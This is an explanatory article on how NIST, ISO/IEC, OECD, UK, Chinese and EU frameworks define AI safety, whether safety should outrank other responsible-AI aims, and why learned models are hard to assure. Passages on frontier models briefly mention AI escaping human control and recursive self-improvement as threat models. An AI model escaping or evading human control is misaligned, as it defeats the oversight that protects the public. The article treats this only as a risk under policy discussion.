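# Safety as a precondition for responsible AI: how regulators and risk frameworks treat the safety of AI systems

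## What do "safe" and "responsible" mean when applied to AI?

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. These systems drive cars, read medical scans, write software and answer questions from the public, and laws, technical standards and company policies require them to be safe. Engineers, lawyers and AI researchers use "safe" in different senses, and none of these quite matches the everyday meaning. "Responsible AI" is a broader term for building and using AI with several aims, including safety.

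The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments (NIST, 2023). NIST's latest documents use "SI" instead of "AI" because a September 29 executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence". The order changes only the name and keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). AI companies, by contrast, typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

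### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

The vocabulary of safety comes from engineering. A common source is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

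A forty-kilogram delivery robot that drives along pavements is a hazard even if it never touches anyone. The risk depends on how badly it could hurt someone and how likely that is. ISO/IEC break the likelihood into three factors: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how probable a hazardous event is (the robot fails to detect a child), and what chance there is to avoid or limit the harm (the child jumps aside). A developer can cut exposure by sending the robot out at night, make the hazardous event rarer with better cameras, and make a collision both easier to avoid and less severe by lowering the top speed.

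Safety is then "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, given the current values of society. The same robot might therefore be safe in a warehouse with trained staff and unsafe in a playground. ISO/IEC hold that every product has some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. They say the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise drafters to name the objective instead where possible, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Applying that advice to "safe AI" would mean stating what the AI is safe from.

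Drafters of standards have to consider both a product's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Intended use is use in line with the information that comes with the product. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children and elderly people. Several definitions of risk, hazard and harm are in circulation, so the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) produced a glossary, the *Risk Lexicon*, to help its staff use the terms consistently.

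### How much rests on "defined conditions"

NIST took its definition of "safe" AI from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 specification. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an AI system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

Read literally, this definition is stricter than Guide 51 in one respect, since it mentions no tolerable level of danger, but much weaker in another, since it covers only the conditions that somebody has defined. Suppose a carmaker tests a pedestrian-detection system on dry roads in daylight and declares those to be its operating conditions. The system can meet the definition even if it detects almost no pedestrians after dark, because darkness is outside those conditions. Narrower conditions make the claim easier to support but less useful to a buyer who also drives at night.

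A claim that an AI system is safe therefore means little unless we know which conditions it covers and who chose them. The developer often does. Guide 51 limits the developer's choice somewhat. People will predictably drive at night, so a carmaker cannot exclude night driving just by leaving it out of the manual. The system also needs a way to stay within its conditions, such as a control that switches the driving feature off at dusk. Even then, conditions can change after testing. NIST warns that the data behind an AI system may change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly, in ways that affect how the system works and are hard to understand.

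The phrase is hardest to apply to a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which developers can build into many products. A chatbot's users can type anything, so nobody can list its conditions of use the way a carmaker lists road types and weather. The developer has to define them loosely or rule out uses that will happen anyway.

### Reliability, robustness, security and fairness

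A system can do well on several other measures and still be unsafe, or do badly on them and hurt nobody.

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A warehouse robot that completes its route at full speed ten thousand times in a row is reliable, but if nobody required it to stop for people, it is unsafe on every run. A robot lawnmower that halts at every shadow and leaves half the lawn uncut is unreliable but safe, because stopping is a harmless way for it to fail. Stopping is not harmless for a ventilator that breathes for a patient, so unreliability in a machine like that is itself a hazard.

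Robustness means maintaining the same level of performance in a variety of circumstances. A chatbot that recommends the same dangerous dose of a painkiller in every language, however the user phrases the question, is robust in this sense. NIST says a robust system should also minimise potential harm when it operates in an unexpected setting. This addition matters because the definition of safety covers only "defined conditions".

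Security means protecting a system against unauthorised access and use. An insulin pump can be secure, because no outsider can read or alter its software, and still be unsafe, because its dosing model learned only from adults and gives a child twice the right dose. Encryption would not fix that error. Official documents often discuss safety and security together. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a workshop bulletin, counts both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as incidents that organisations must manage. The two overlap in practice, since an intruder who can change the pump's dosing has breached its security and made it unsafe.

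Fairness covers equality, equity and the control of harmful bias. A skin-cancer screening tool that misses four in ten melanomas in every ethnic group treats the groups equally but is unsafe for all of them. A CV filter that marks down women is unfair, but it falls outside Guide 51's definition of harm because it doesn't damage anyone's health or property. A screening tool that misses more melanomas on dark skin than on light skin is both unfair and unsafe, because its bias puts patients with dark skin in physical danger.

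### Two uses of "AI safety"

People who work on machines, vehicles and medical devices use "AI safety" to mean an extension of product and industrial safety. They ask whether a particular product, in a particular setting, will crush a hand, hit a cyclist or miss a tumour. The harm is usually accidental, and established kinds of product often have injury records that can be used to estimate how frequent it is.

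Many AI researchers and policymakers instead use "safety" to mean preventing severe harm from very capable general-purpose models, the most advanced of which are called frontier models. They worry, for example, that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack, or that AI could escape human control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, quoted by Giella, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems make better AI systems. Such harm may come from someone who intends it or from the model's own actions, and there is no long record of past catastrophes from which to calculate its probability.

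The NIST definition does not distinguish between these two uses. A model that gives a terrorist working instructions for a pathogen endangers human life just as a badly programmed robot does, and the definition sets no limit on the size of the harm or the number of people affected. The two uses differ in the conditions they have to cover. ISO/IEC illustrate predictable behaviour with children, elderly people and people with disabilities, as users who may make mistakes. For a frontier model, the conditions also have to include users who are trying to do harm and will look for ways around the safeguards.

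The two traditions also meet in policy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, says there is no common way to tell when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed set of safeguards for each level of risk. Borrowing from industrial safety, it would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners would check the safeguards. This approach works better for severity than for probability. An inspector can measure how much radioactive material a building holds, but what a model can do depends partly on who is using it and with what tools. Agencies would also test the levels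 against real incidents, which might help, though the worst harms on the proposal's list have the fewest incidents to test against.

Misra and Mitra (2024) stretch the term further in *Navigating AI Safety*, arguing that safety also involves fairness, transparency and the institutions around a system. They point out that a model may detect disease well and still fail to improve healthcare if it does not fit the way patients receive care. This agrees with the engineering view that risk always depends on how and where people use a thing. But if "safety" also includes fairness and transparency, no word is left for freedom from intolerable physical risk, and it becomes hard to say that a system is fair but unsafe.

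### What "responsible AI" covers

Responsible AI is the wider term, and NIST names three core concepts in it: human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability. Social responsibility is an organisation's responsibility for the effects of its decisions on society and the environment. Sustainability means meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. The resulting technology should also be equitable and accountable, and the professionals who build or deploy it should recognise how much influence they have over other people.

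In this account, "responsible" describes how people and organisations act. NIST uses "trustworthy" for the systems themselves and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It works correctly and dependably for its purpose, is safe, and can withstand attacks and unexpected events. It protects privacy and manages harmful bias. Its users can learn how it reached an output and what that output means, and the organisation behind it is open about the system and answers for its effects.

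Safety is one of seven entries, and whether it should come before the others is a separate dispute. A company that releases an untested system has behaved irresponsibly even if the system happens to hurt nobody, and a careful company can still release one that turns out to be dangerous. Responsibility also covers the choice of whether to use AI at all, since NIST makes everyone involved jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose.

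This account dates from 2023 and is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

### Models and systems, developers and deployers

A model is the trained mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model together with the software, sensors, interfaces and safeguards through which people use it. The same language model might be used in a homework helper and in a hospital's triage tool, where a wrong answer may harm a patient rather than lose a pupil a mark. The system can also be safer than the model, for instance if a nurse reviews every triage decision or a filter blocks certain answers. Product safety assessments therefore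 cover the whole system in its setting. People working on frontier models often assess the model itself as well, because one model ends up in thousands of systems and anyone who obtains a copy can run it without the original safeguards.

The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it under its own authority. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from the software firm that built it, the bank is the deployer and the firm is the developer. A bank that trains its own tool is both. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the US, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The framework covers vendor risk as a separate component because a bank may depend on a model it did not build. EU law gives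 different duties to deployers and providers, and defines a provider as the party that places a system on the market under its own name.

### Laws, technical standards and voluntary frameworks

Demands for safe AI appear in laws, technical standards and voluntary frameworks, which differ in the consequences of ignoring them. A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can penalise those who break it. A technical standard is a detailed specification that a committee of experts agrees on, and it is usually optional unless a law or a contract requires it. A voluntary framework gives organisations a method for managing risk and carries no penalty of its own.

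The EU's 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI, places strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Companies that follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are legally presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, describes the voluntary NIST framework as non-binding.

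## Does safety come before the other aims of responsible AI?

People who call safety a precondition for responsible AI can mean at least three things, and each would require different actions from a developer.

If safety is a precondition for responsible AI, this could mean that nobody may release a system until someone has shown that it is safe. New medicines are treated this way. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug only after extensive tests in laboratories and on people, with the burden of proof on the developer. Another reading is strict priority, under which a developer may never give up any safety for another aim, such as privacy or ease of use. A third reading is that safety is a necessary part of responsible AI. A system that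 is not safe enough is not responsible, whatever its other merits, but once it is safe enough, people can weigh further safety against other things they want.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two triage tools, which rank emergency patients by urgency. Out of every 100,000 patients, tool A wrongly sends home 9 who are seriously ill, and it gives no reasons for its rankings. Tool B wrongly sends home 10, but it explains each ranking to the nurses. The hospital will accept at most 20 such errors. If safety is a gate, both tools pass as long as there is good evidence for those figures, and the hospital can choose B for its explanations. If safety has strict priority, the hospital must buy A. If safety is a necessary part of responsible AI, both tools are safe enough to count as responsible, and the hospital must weigh 100,000 explanations against one more dangerous mistake.

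Treating safety as a gate differs from treating it as a necessary part of responsible AI in the evidence each requires. If nobody has tested tool C, but it would in fact send home only 5 patients, it fails the gate because its safety hasn't been shown, yet it has all the safety that a responsible system needs. In an epidemic that left no triage nurses available, a hospital might reasonably use C untested. Someone who sees safety as a necessary part can still ask for evidence, but can let the amount vary with the circumstances.

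Philosophers call strict priority "lexical" because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to rank basic liberties above economic gains. Giving safety this kind of priority would be awkward in engineering, because two systems almost never carry exactly the same risk, so fairness, privacy and cost would hardly ever affect the choice between them.

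### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023, is a good test of whether safety comes before the other aims, because it is influential and has passages that could support different answers. Dhiman (2026) writes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. NIST intends the framework to be voluntary and to suit any sector or use, so it cannot impose a legal precondition, but an organisation can use it to set its own.

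The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. If the hospital followed them, governing would mean deciding who answers for the triage tool, how much risk the hospital tolerates and who can stop the project. This work continues throughout and includes fostering what the framework calls a "safety-first mindset". To map the risks, staff would write down where the tool will run, which patients it will rank and what could go wrong. They might notice that its developer trained it only on adults. After mapping, they should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. To measure the risks, they would test the tool, including on children and on cases unlike its training data. To manage the risks, they would decide whether to deploy the tool, deal with the worst risks first and keep a way to switch it off. Staff would return to the earlier steps as patients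 or software change.

Two of these functions include something close to a precondition for going ahead with a system. Under "measure", an organisation should demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely. Under "manage", the organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed. Elsewhere the framework advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system that presents unacceptable risk, for example where severe harm is already occurring. But "measure" also includes demonstrating that the system is valid and reliable, so safety isn't the only thing to show in advance. The organisation also sets its own risk tolerance, so it chooses how strict the safety condition is.

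NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system has "valid and reliable" as its base. Safety sits on that base beside security and resilience, explainability, privacy and fairness, while accountability and transparency form a vertical box because they relate to all the others. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. It makes sense as a base, since a triage tool whose rankings are unrelated to urgency could be safe only by luck. But being the base doesn't make validity and reliability the most important characteristic. NIST calls them a necessary condition of trustworthiness, which is different from a condition of safety. For example, a robot lawnmower that stops at every shadow is safe but can't be trusted to mow the lawn.

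NIST comes closest to giving safety strict priority when it says that risks of serious injury or death call for "the most urgent prioritization and most thorough ...". An organisation following this guidance would deal with those risks first and most carefully, but it wouldn't have to give up every other aim for the smallest further reduction in risk. The priority also depends on severity, so it doesn't extend to a robot that might only scratch furniture, even though damage to property is also a safety matter.

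The passages on trade-offs are more direct evidence against giving safety strict priority. According to NIST, trustworthy AI requires balancing the characteristics according to the context of use, and they rarely all apply in every setting. An organisation may have to choose between interpretability and privacy, or between interpretability and predictive accuracy. Where data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects fairness. None of these examples involves giving up safety, but NIST doesn't exempt safety from the balancing. It gives no formula for making these trade-offs. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it.

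NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Read literally, this would mean that a system's overall score is its lowest score on the seven characteristics, so excellent scores on the other six could not make up for poor safety. This fits the idea that safety is necessary, but it applies equally to privacy and fairness, so it gives safety no precedence over them.

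The framework's July 2024 supplement for generative AI does not rank risks either. It identifies twelve risk areas and, according to Dhiman, suggests more than two hundred actions. The list of areas is alphabetical and includes both intellectual property and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Overall, the framework supports treating safety as a necessary part of trustworthy AI, and as more urgent where people could die. It also recommends a gate that each organisation operates for itself.

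NIST (2023) describes the framework as a living document, and the illustration for its draft of version 2.0 still has the same four functions. The switch from "AI" to "SI" also shows in the title of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from NIST's AI centre, which has itself been renamed from CAISI to CAISSI. Giella reports that some other federal agencies still write "AI". The White House order behind the change also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That definition could matter more than the name, because if it covered only the most capable systems, it might be unclear whether a hospital's triage tool still belonged in an "SI" framework.

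### Other standards and principles

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 on how organisations manage AI, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on individuals, groups and society. It supplies 38 controls under nine objectives, and the organisation may leave out controls if it justifies the omission. An annex lists safety, in alphabetical order, among eleven objectives an organisation might adopt. An accredited body can certify the organisation, typically for three years with yearly audits. Dhiman stresses that the certificate covers the organisation's processes and not the release of any particular system. The definition of unacceptable risk has to come from the context, a contract or the law, so a certified company could follow every required process and still sell a dangerous robot.

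ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk and sets no requirements, so organisations can't be certified against it. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management guide, to AI. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can avoid a risk by not starting an activity, but it can also make an informed decision to keep the risk, or take more risk to pursue an opportunity. An organisation that follows this guidance weighs safety against its other objectives, unless its own policy or the law forbids this.

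The principles that governments have adopted are shorter and less specific. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed five principles for AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. One covers robustness, security and safety, and calls for systems that pose no "unreasonable" safety risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. The other four concern inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, and accountability. The OECD presents all five as complementary and asks governments to consider them as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with giving any one of them strict priority.

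The UK government set out five principles in its white paper *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (2023). "Safety, security and robustness" comes first, followed by transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. The order has no legal effect, because the government did not write the principles into law. It asked existing regulators to apply them, using their own judgement where two principles conflict. A medicines regulator can therefore put safety first while a competition regulator puts fairness first.

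China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from the national committee on cybersecurity standards, uses the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The framework applies it to biased outputs, leaked data and threats to national security as well as to loss of control over AI, so the title doesn't show that safety outranks other aims. It grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. Version 1.0, from 2024, made innovative development a priority but also called the prevention of safety risks the starting point and ultimate goal, so it is difficult to say that either comes first.

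| Document | Where safety stands | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | One of seven characteristics, with the most urgent treatment for risks of death or serious injury | The organisation should stop if it judges the risk unacceptable; there is no penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | One of eleven possible objectives in an annex | Bad processes can cost an organisation its certificate; a dangerous product does not automatically do so |
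| ISO/IEC 23894 | One objective among several in managing risk | The organisation reduces, avoids or knowingly keeps the risk |
| OECD principles | Shares one of five principles with robustness and security | People should be able to override, repair or retire the system; the principles carry no sanction |
| UK principles | Shares the first of five principles with security and robustness | A regulator may act, if its existing powers allow |
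| China's framework 2.0 | The heading for almost every kind of AI risk | Organisations should take countermeasures; penalties come from separate laws |

None of these documents gives safety strict priority, and none sets a safety condition for release that an outside body enforces. They can gain legal force in other ways. Colorado's original AI law let companies base a defence on following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as Dhiman notes. Safety conditions for release do exist elsewhere, mostly in binding law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that a developer that signs it must keep a model off the market if its systemic risks are unacceptable.

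### The argument for putting safety first

The official documents mostly stop short of giving safety priority over the other aims of responsible AI, but there might be a good argument that they should. The usual argument has three premises.

The first premise is that some harms, such as a patient's death, cannot be undone. Other harms can be remedied. For example, a company can rewrite a confusing explanation or compensate someone whose loan application it wrongly rejected. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that waiting has extra value when a step is irreversible and better information is expected.

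Irreversible harm can justify delaying a release, but only if the developer learns something from the delay. Suppose a system would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case it brings no benefit and causes a permanent loss of 200. Releasing it now has an expected value of 70, which is 90 of expected benefit minus 20 of expected loss. Waiting for a one-year trial that is certain to find any flaw has an expected value of 81, because the developer gives up a year of benefit but never releases a flawed system. If people could stop the harm early, so that the loss was only 20, releasing now would be worth 88 and waiting would still be worth 81. If the loss was 200 but the trial could not detect the flaw, waiting would be worth only 61.

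This premise supports giving priority to severe and irreversible harms of any type, which only partly overlap with safety harms. Many safety harms are minor or easy to repair, such as a dented fence. Some harms outside the engineering definition are permanent. Nobody can make leaked medical records private again, or give back three years that someone spent in prison because of a biased risk score. NIST's wording about serious injury or death is close to this priority but doesn't cover the years lost in prison.

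The second premise is that the other benefits of AI depend on the system not injuring people. An insulin pump that keeps its data private and explains every dose is worthless if the doses kill. This seems right for severe dangers, but it shows only that a system must be safe enough for its other merits to matter. Once the pump is about as safe as a careful nurse, its privacy features are valuable even if it gets no safer. Surgery and cars are useful even though they injure some of the people they are meant to serve. Safety also depends on the other aims. Investigators may need a transparent system to find out why a pump overdosed a child, and a screening tool has to perform well on dark skin to be safe for patients with dark skin. By this kind of reasoning, validity has at least as good a claim to come first, and NIST put it first.

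The last premise is that trust depends on safety. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. One injury can evidently end a whole programme. But regulators also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, so the company lost trust through a lack of openness as well. According to NIST, trustworthy AI depends on accountability, which presupposes transparency. If safety ranks first because trust depends on it, accountability and transparency must rank alongside it. People can also trust a dangerous system for years if its failures are hard to see.

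Together, the premises give fairly strong support for a minimum requirement against severe and irreversible harm, and for treating safety in general as necessary for a responsible system. They don't justify giving safety strict priority, because none of them shows that a tiny gain in safety is worth any loss to another aim, however large.

### Delay also costs lives

Critics of requiring safety before release point out that people may die while a useful system is held back. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, modelled American road deaths if driverless cars were introduced when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

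Defenders of putting safety first can accept this. Lives lost to delay are themselves a safety matter, so the result is an argument against a very high safety threshold, not against giving safety priority. A threshold of "safer than what people use now" would allow cars that are 10% safer. Somebody would still have to show that they are 10% safer, because without that evidence the same policy could release cars that are 10% worse.

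The defenders face a harder problem, because the people who die may not be the people who would have died otherwise. A driverless car might save several drunk drivers and kill a cyclist whom a human would have noticed. This is a gain in total lives saved. But someone who thinks a company has a stronger duty not to kill than to rescue will want a stricter safety threshold than the totals suggest, and traffic data can't resolve that disagreement.

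### No system is free of risk

Giving safety strict priority over the other aims of responsible AI is hard to defend if safety means the absence of risk. The way to minimise the risk from a triage tool, for example, is usually not to use it, so a developer who followed the rule literally would release very little.

The standard reply is that safety means freedom from intolerable risk, as in the ISO/IEC definition, so a system can meet the requirement without being perfect and the developer can then turn to other aims. But someone has to set the threshold for tolerable risk, and people normally accept more risk from something that does them more good. Patients tolerate side effects from a cancer drug that they would never accept from a cough syrup. If benefits help to decide what is tolerable, then the other aims have already shaped the safety threshold before a developer applies it. Putting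 safety first would then be a much weaker rule than it sounds, though it would still stop a developer from reopening the threshold whenever a deadline approaches.

### What priority does to fairness and rights

A company has limited testers and time. If managers hear that safety comes first and take "safety" to mean preventing physical injury, or only catastrophes, checking a CV filter for bias may never become a priority.

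In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh object to the assumption that work on AI safety must be about existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. They argue that this assumption may exclude researchers who come to safety from other directions, mislead the public about the field, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of catastrophe. Their literature review found much research on practical problems in current systems, such as inputs designed to fool a model and methods for explaining its outputs. They argue for a broader idea of safety that includes both this research and work on existential risk. On that view, putting safety first could not mean neglecting faults in current systems, such as a faulty insulin pump, to prepare for a future superintelligence.

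Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025). They argue that, on the best concept of AI safety, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. This "Safety Conception" covers bias, misinformation and privacy. They regret the tendency to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems or to treat it as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that people should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of effort.

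When safety is defined this broadly, it can no longer crowd out fairness, because unfair treatment is one of the harms it covers. But "safety first" then gives little guidance. A hospital that has to choose between missing fewer emergencies and treating patients more equally has safety reasons for both, so it still has to weigh how severe and likely each harm is and how many people it affects. This may be the right way to choose, but it is a reason to give up the claim that safety comes first. The narrower engineering definition keeps that claim meaningful but makes it much harder to answer the objection that safety crowds out fairness.

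Regulators could set more than one condition for release. A rule against releasing a tool that is likely to kill patients can exist alongside a rule against releasing one that discriminates unlawfully, and neither has to outrank the other. The rules would conflict only if a developer could not meet both, and the developer would then have to redesign the tool or abandon it. This approach does not protect aims that have no such rule, and governments can change their minds about which aims deserve one. For example, the White House gave NIST an instruction on diversity, equity and inclusion but no equivalent instruction on physical safety. That decision was based on politics, not on an argument about priority, but it shows how an aim can lose ground while the position of safety stays the same.

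### Precaution and general-purpose models

Under the precautionary principle, strict regulation of a new technology's release is justified when its effects are scientifically uncertain, especially if they could be serious or irreversible. AEI argues that this approach suits older AI systems better than generative models such as those behind ChatGPT, which come from a different computing paradigm. It proposes case-based regulation of specific applications instead of one general regime.

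A drug company tests one compound for a named illness at a set dose, but the developer of a language model can't run an equivalent trial, because the same model may draft wedding speeches in one product and advise on painkillers in another. If approval required proof of safety in every possible use, no language model could be approved. Checking the painkiller adviser as a medical product is far more manageable, and people who understand the dangers of an overdose would assess it.

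Rules on applications do less to prevent harms that a model can cause without being built into a product. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, that person can use it directly, and no sectoral regulator will anticipate it. The harm could be enormous, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), it can't withdraw the model, because anyone can copy them. The argument from irreversibility is strongest in such cases. A safety requirement for releasing such a model can be narrow. The developer would have to show that the model, with its safeguards, does not give meaningful help with a short list of catastrophic acts, but the requirement need not cover ordinary uses such as writing speeches. Even this narrower requirement assumes that tests can reveal what a model is able to do. A trial that finds nothing may have missed a danger,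 as in the numerical example, where people went without the benefits for a year and the flawed system was released anyway.

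## When is a statistical model safe?

Engineers make brakes, aircraft and chemical plants safe by deciding what each part must do and then checking that it does it. This method doesn't suit a statistical model, which gets its behaviour from patterns in data, so nobody has written down what it must do in each situation. The model will also make some mistakes however carefully its developer trains it. A few of those mistakes might kill someone, while thousands of others have no effect on anyone.

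### Why learned models are different

Engineers usually start with a list of hazards. They estimate each risk, write requirements that would make it tolerable, build the parts to meet them, and test the parts and then the whole machine. One requirement for the mechanical brake of a forklift truck might be that the truck stops within three metres when fully loaded. An inspector can measure that distance and trace it to the thickness of the brake pads.

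Suppose the truck should also brake by itself when someone steps in front of it. Nobody knows how to define a person in terms of pixels, so the developer can't write "brake if there is a person in the image" as an exact rule. Instead, the developer collects thousands of photographs, marks the people in them, and runs a program that adjusts the millions of numbers in a neural network until its answers mostly match the marks. The training examples then serve as the specification, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

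This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can photograph every scene. The developer has to assume that a scene between two familiar ones should get an answer between theirs. If no photograph shows a person crouching behind a pallet, the specification leaves out crouching people, and that gap is harder for a reviewer to spot than a missing line in a written document.

Some errors also remain after training. The training program reduces an average error score, which rarely reaches zero, and even a score of zero on the training photographs wouldn't guarantee accuracy on new ones. Common scenes affect the average more than rare ones, so the model tends to do worst on rare scenes. The National Academies point out that an error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, while standards for critical subsystems allow for failure rates below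 one in a billion. These rates measure different things, mislabelled images in one case and failures of parts such as brakes in the other, but the report is probably right that better training alone can't close such a wide gap.

A detector can miss a person even when no part of it has broken. Its output is then the same as it would be for an empty aisle, and it may have high confidence. Carmakers have met this problem in driver assistance, and the international standard ISO 21448 now covers hazards that arise when a system works as intended but encounters a situation it can't handle.

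One remedy is to let the model decline to answer when it is unsure, so that a person can take over. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explained why this can fail. A classifier is usually least confident near the boundary between two categories, where its training examples of each overlap. Where it had no training examples, the training method alone determines the position of the boundary, and an unfamiliar input may lie far from it. The model can then be very confident about that input. Varshney recommended that a person check rare combinations of features, whatever the model's confidence.

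A person or a system has to notice that a combination is rare. Developers can add a novelty detector to do this, but it makes errors too, because a neural network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. A network trained on people walking upright might have no internal feature that distinguishes a person lying on the floor from a roll of carpet, and it would then treat the person as a familiar object.

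Examining a model's inner workings gives little help in judging whether it is safe. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that engineers can describe a conventional controller with explicit equations and analyse its stability, whereas a neural network's behaviour is only implicit in its numbers. Nobody can inspect those numbers to find the situations that training missed. A model can also be right for a bad reason. The National Academies describe a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs, which would work well on most photographs but badly on a dog in winter. Developers therefore depend heavily on testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider insufficient on its own.

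Updating a model can also introduce new faults. Replacing a forklift's brake pads doesn't change its steering, but retraining a network can change any of its parameters. A developer who adds photographs of crouching people may therefore make the model worse at recognising people on ladders. Freezing the model isn't a good solution either, because new vehicles, clothing and obstacles keep appearing. The National Academies want developers of systems in such open environments to keep detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining. Each round of retraining produces a somewhat different model, so evidence about the old one may not apply to it.

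### Distribution shift and two kinds of uncertainty

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It can happen because the training data left out some operating conditions, or because the developer used simulated scenes that differ from real ones. The mix of cases can also change. For example, a model trained to read scans at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for military veterans, where conditions that were rare in its training data are common. In all these cases, the error rate rises even if the model itself has not changed.

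Uncertainty about a model's answer comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the world or in the measurements. More training photographs won't help when a rack hides a person from the camera, but a second camera or a lower speed might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more or better data could reduce. Developers can get some idea of which kind they face by plotting accuracy against the amount of training data. If the curve is still rising, more data should help.

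Varshney's 2016 paper defined safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities of harmful events are known, and epistemic uncertainty applies when they are unknown. Standard machine learning addresses only risk, because it minimises average error on a sample and assumes that future cases will resemble the sample.

He objected to relying on this average for several reasons. The sample might come from the wrong population, or include almost none of the rare cases in which accidents happen. An average over millions of cases is also of little use for judging a medical model that doctors will use on a handful of patients, for whom the worst error may matter more than the typical one. And the score that training minimises usually counts wrong answers rather than injuries.

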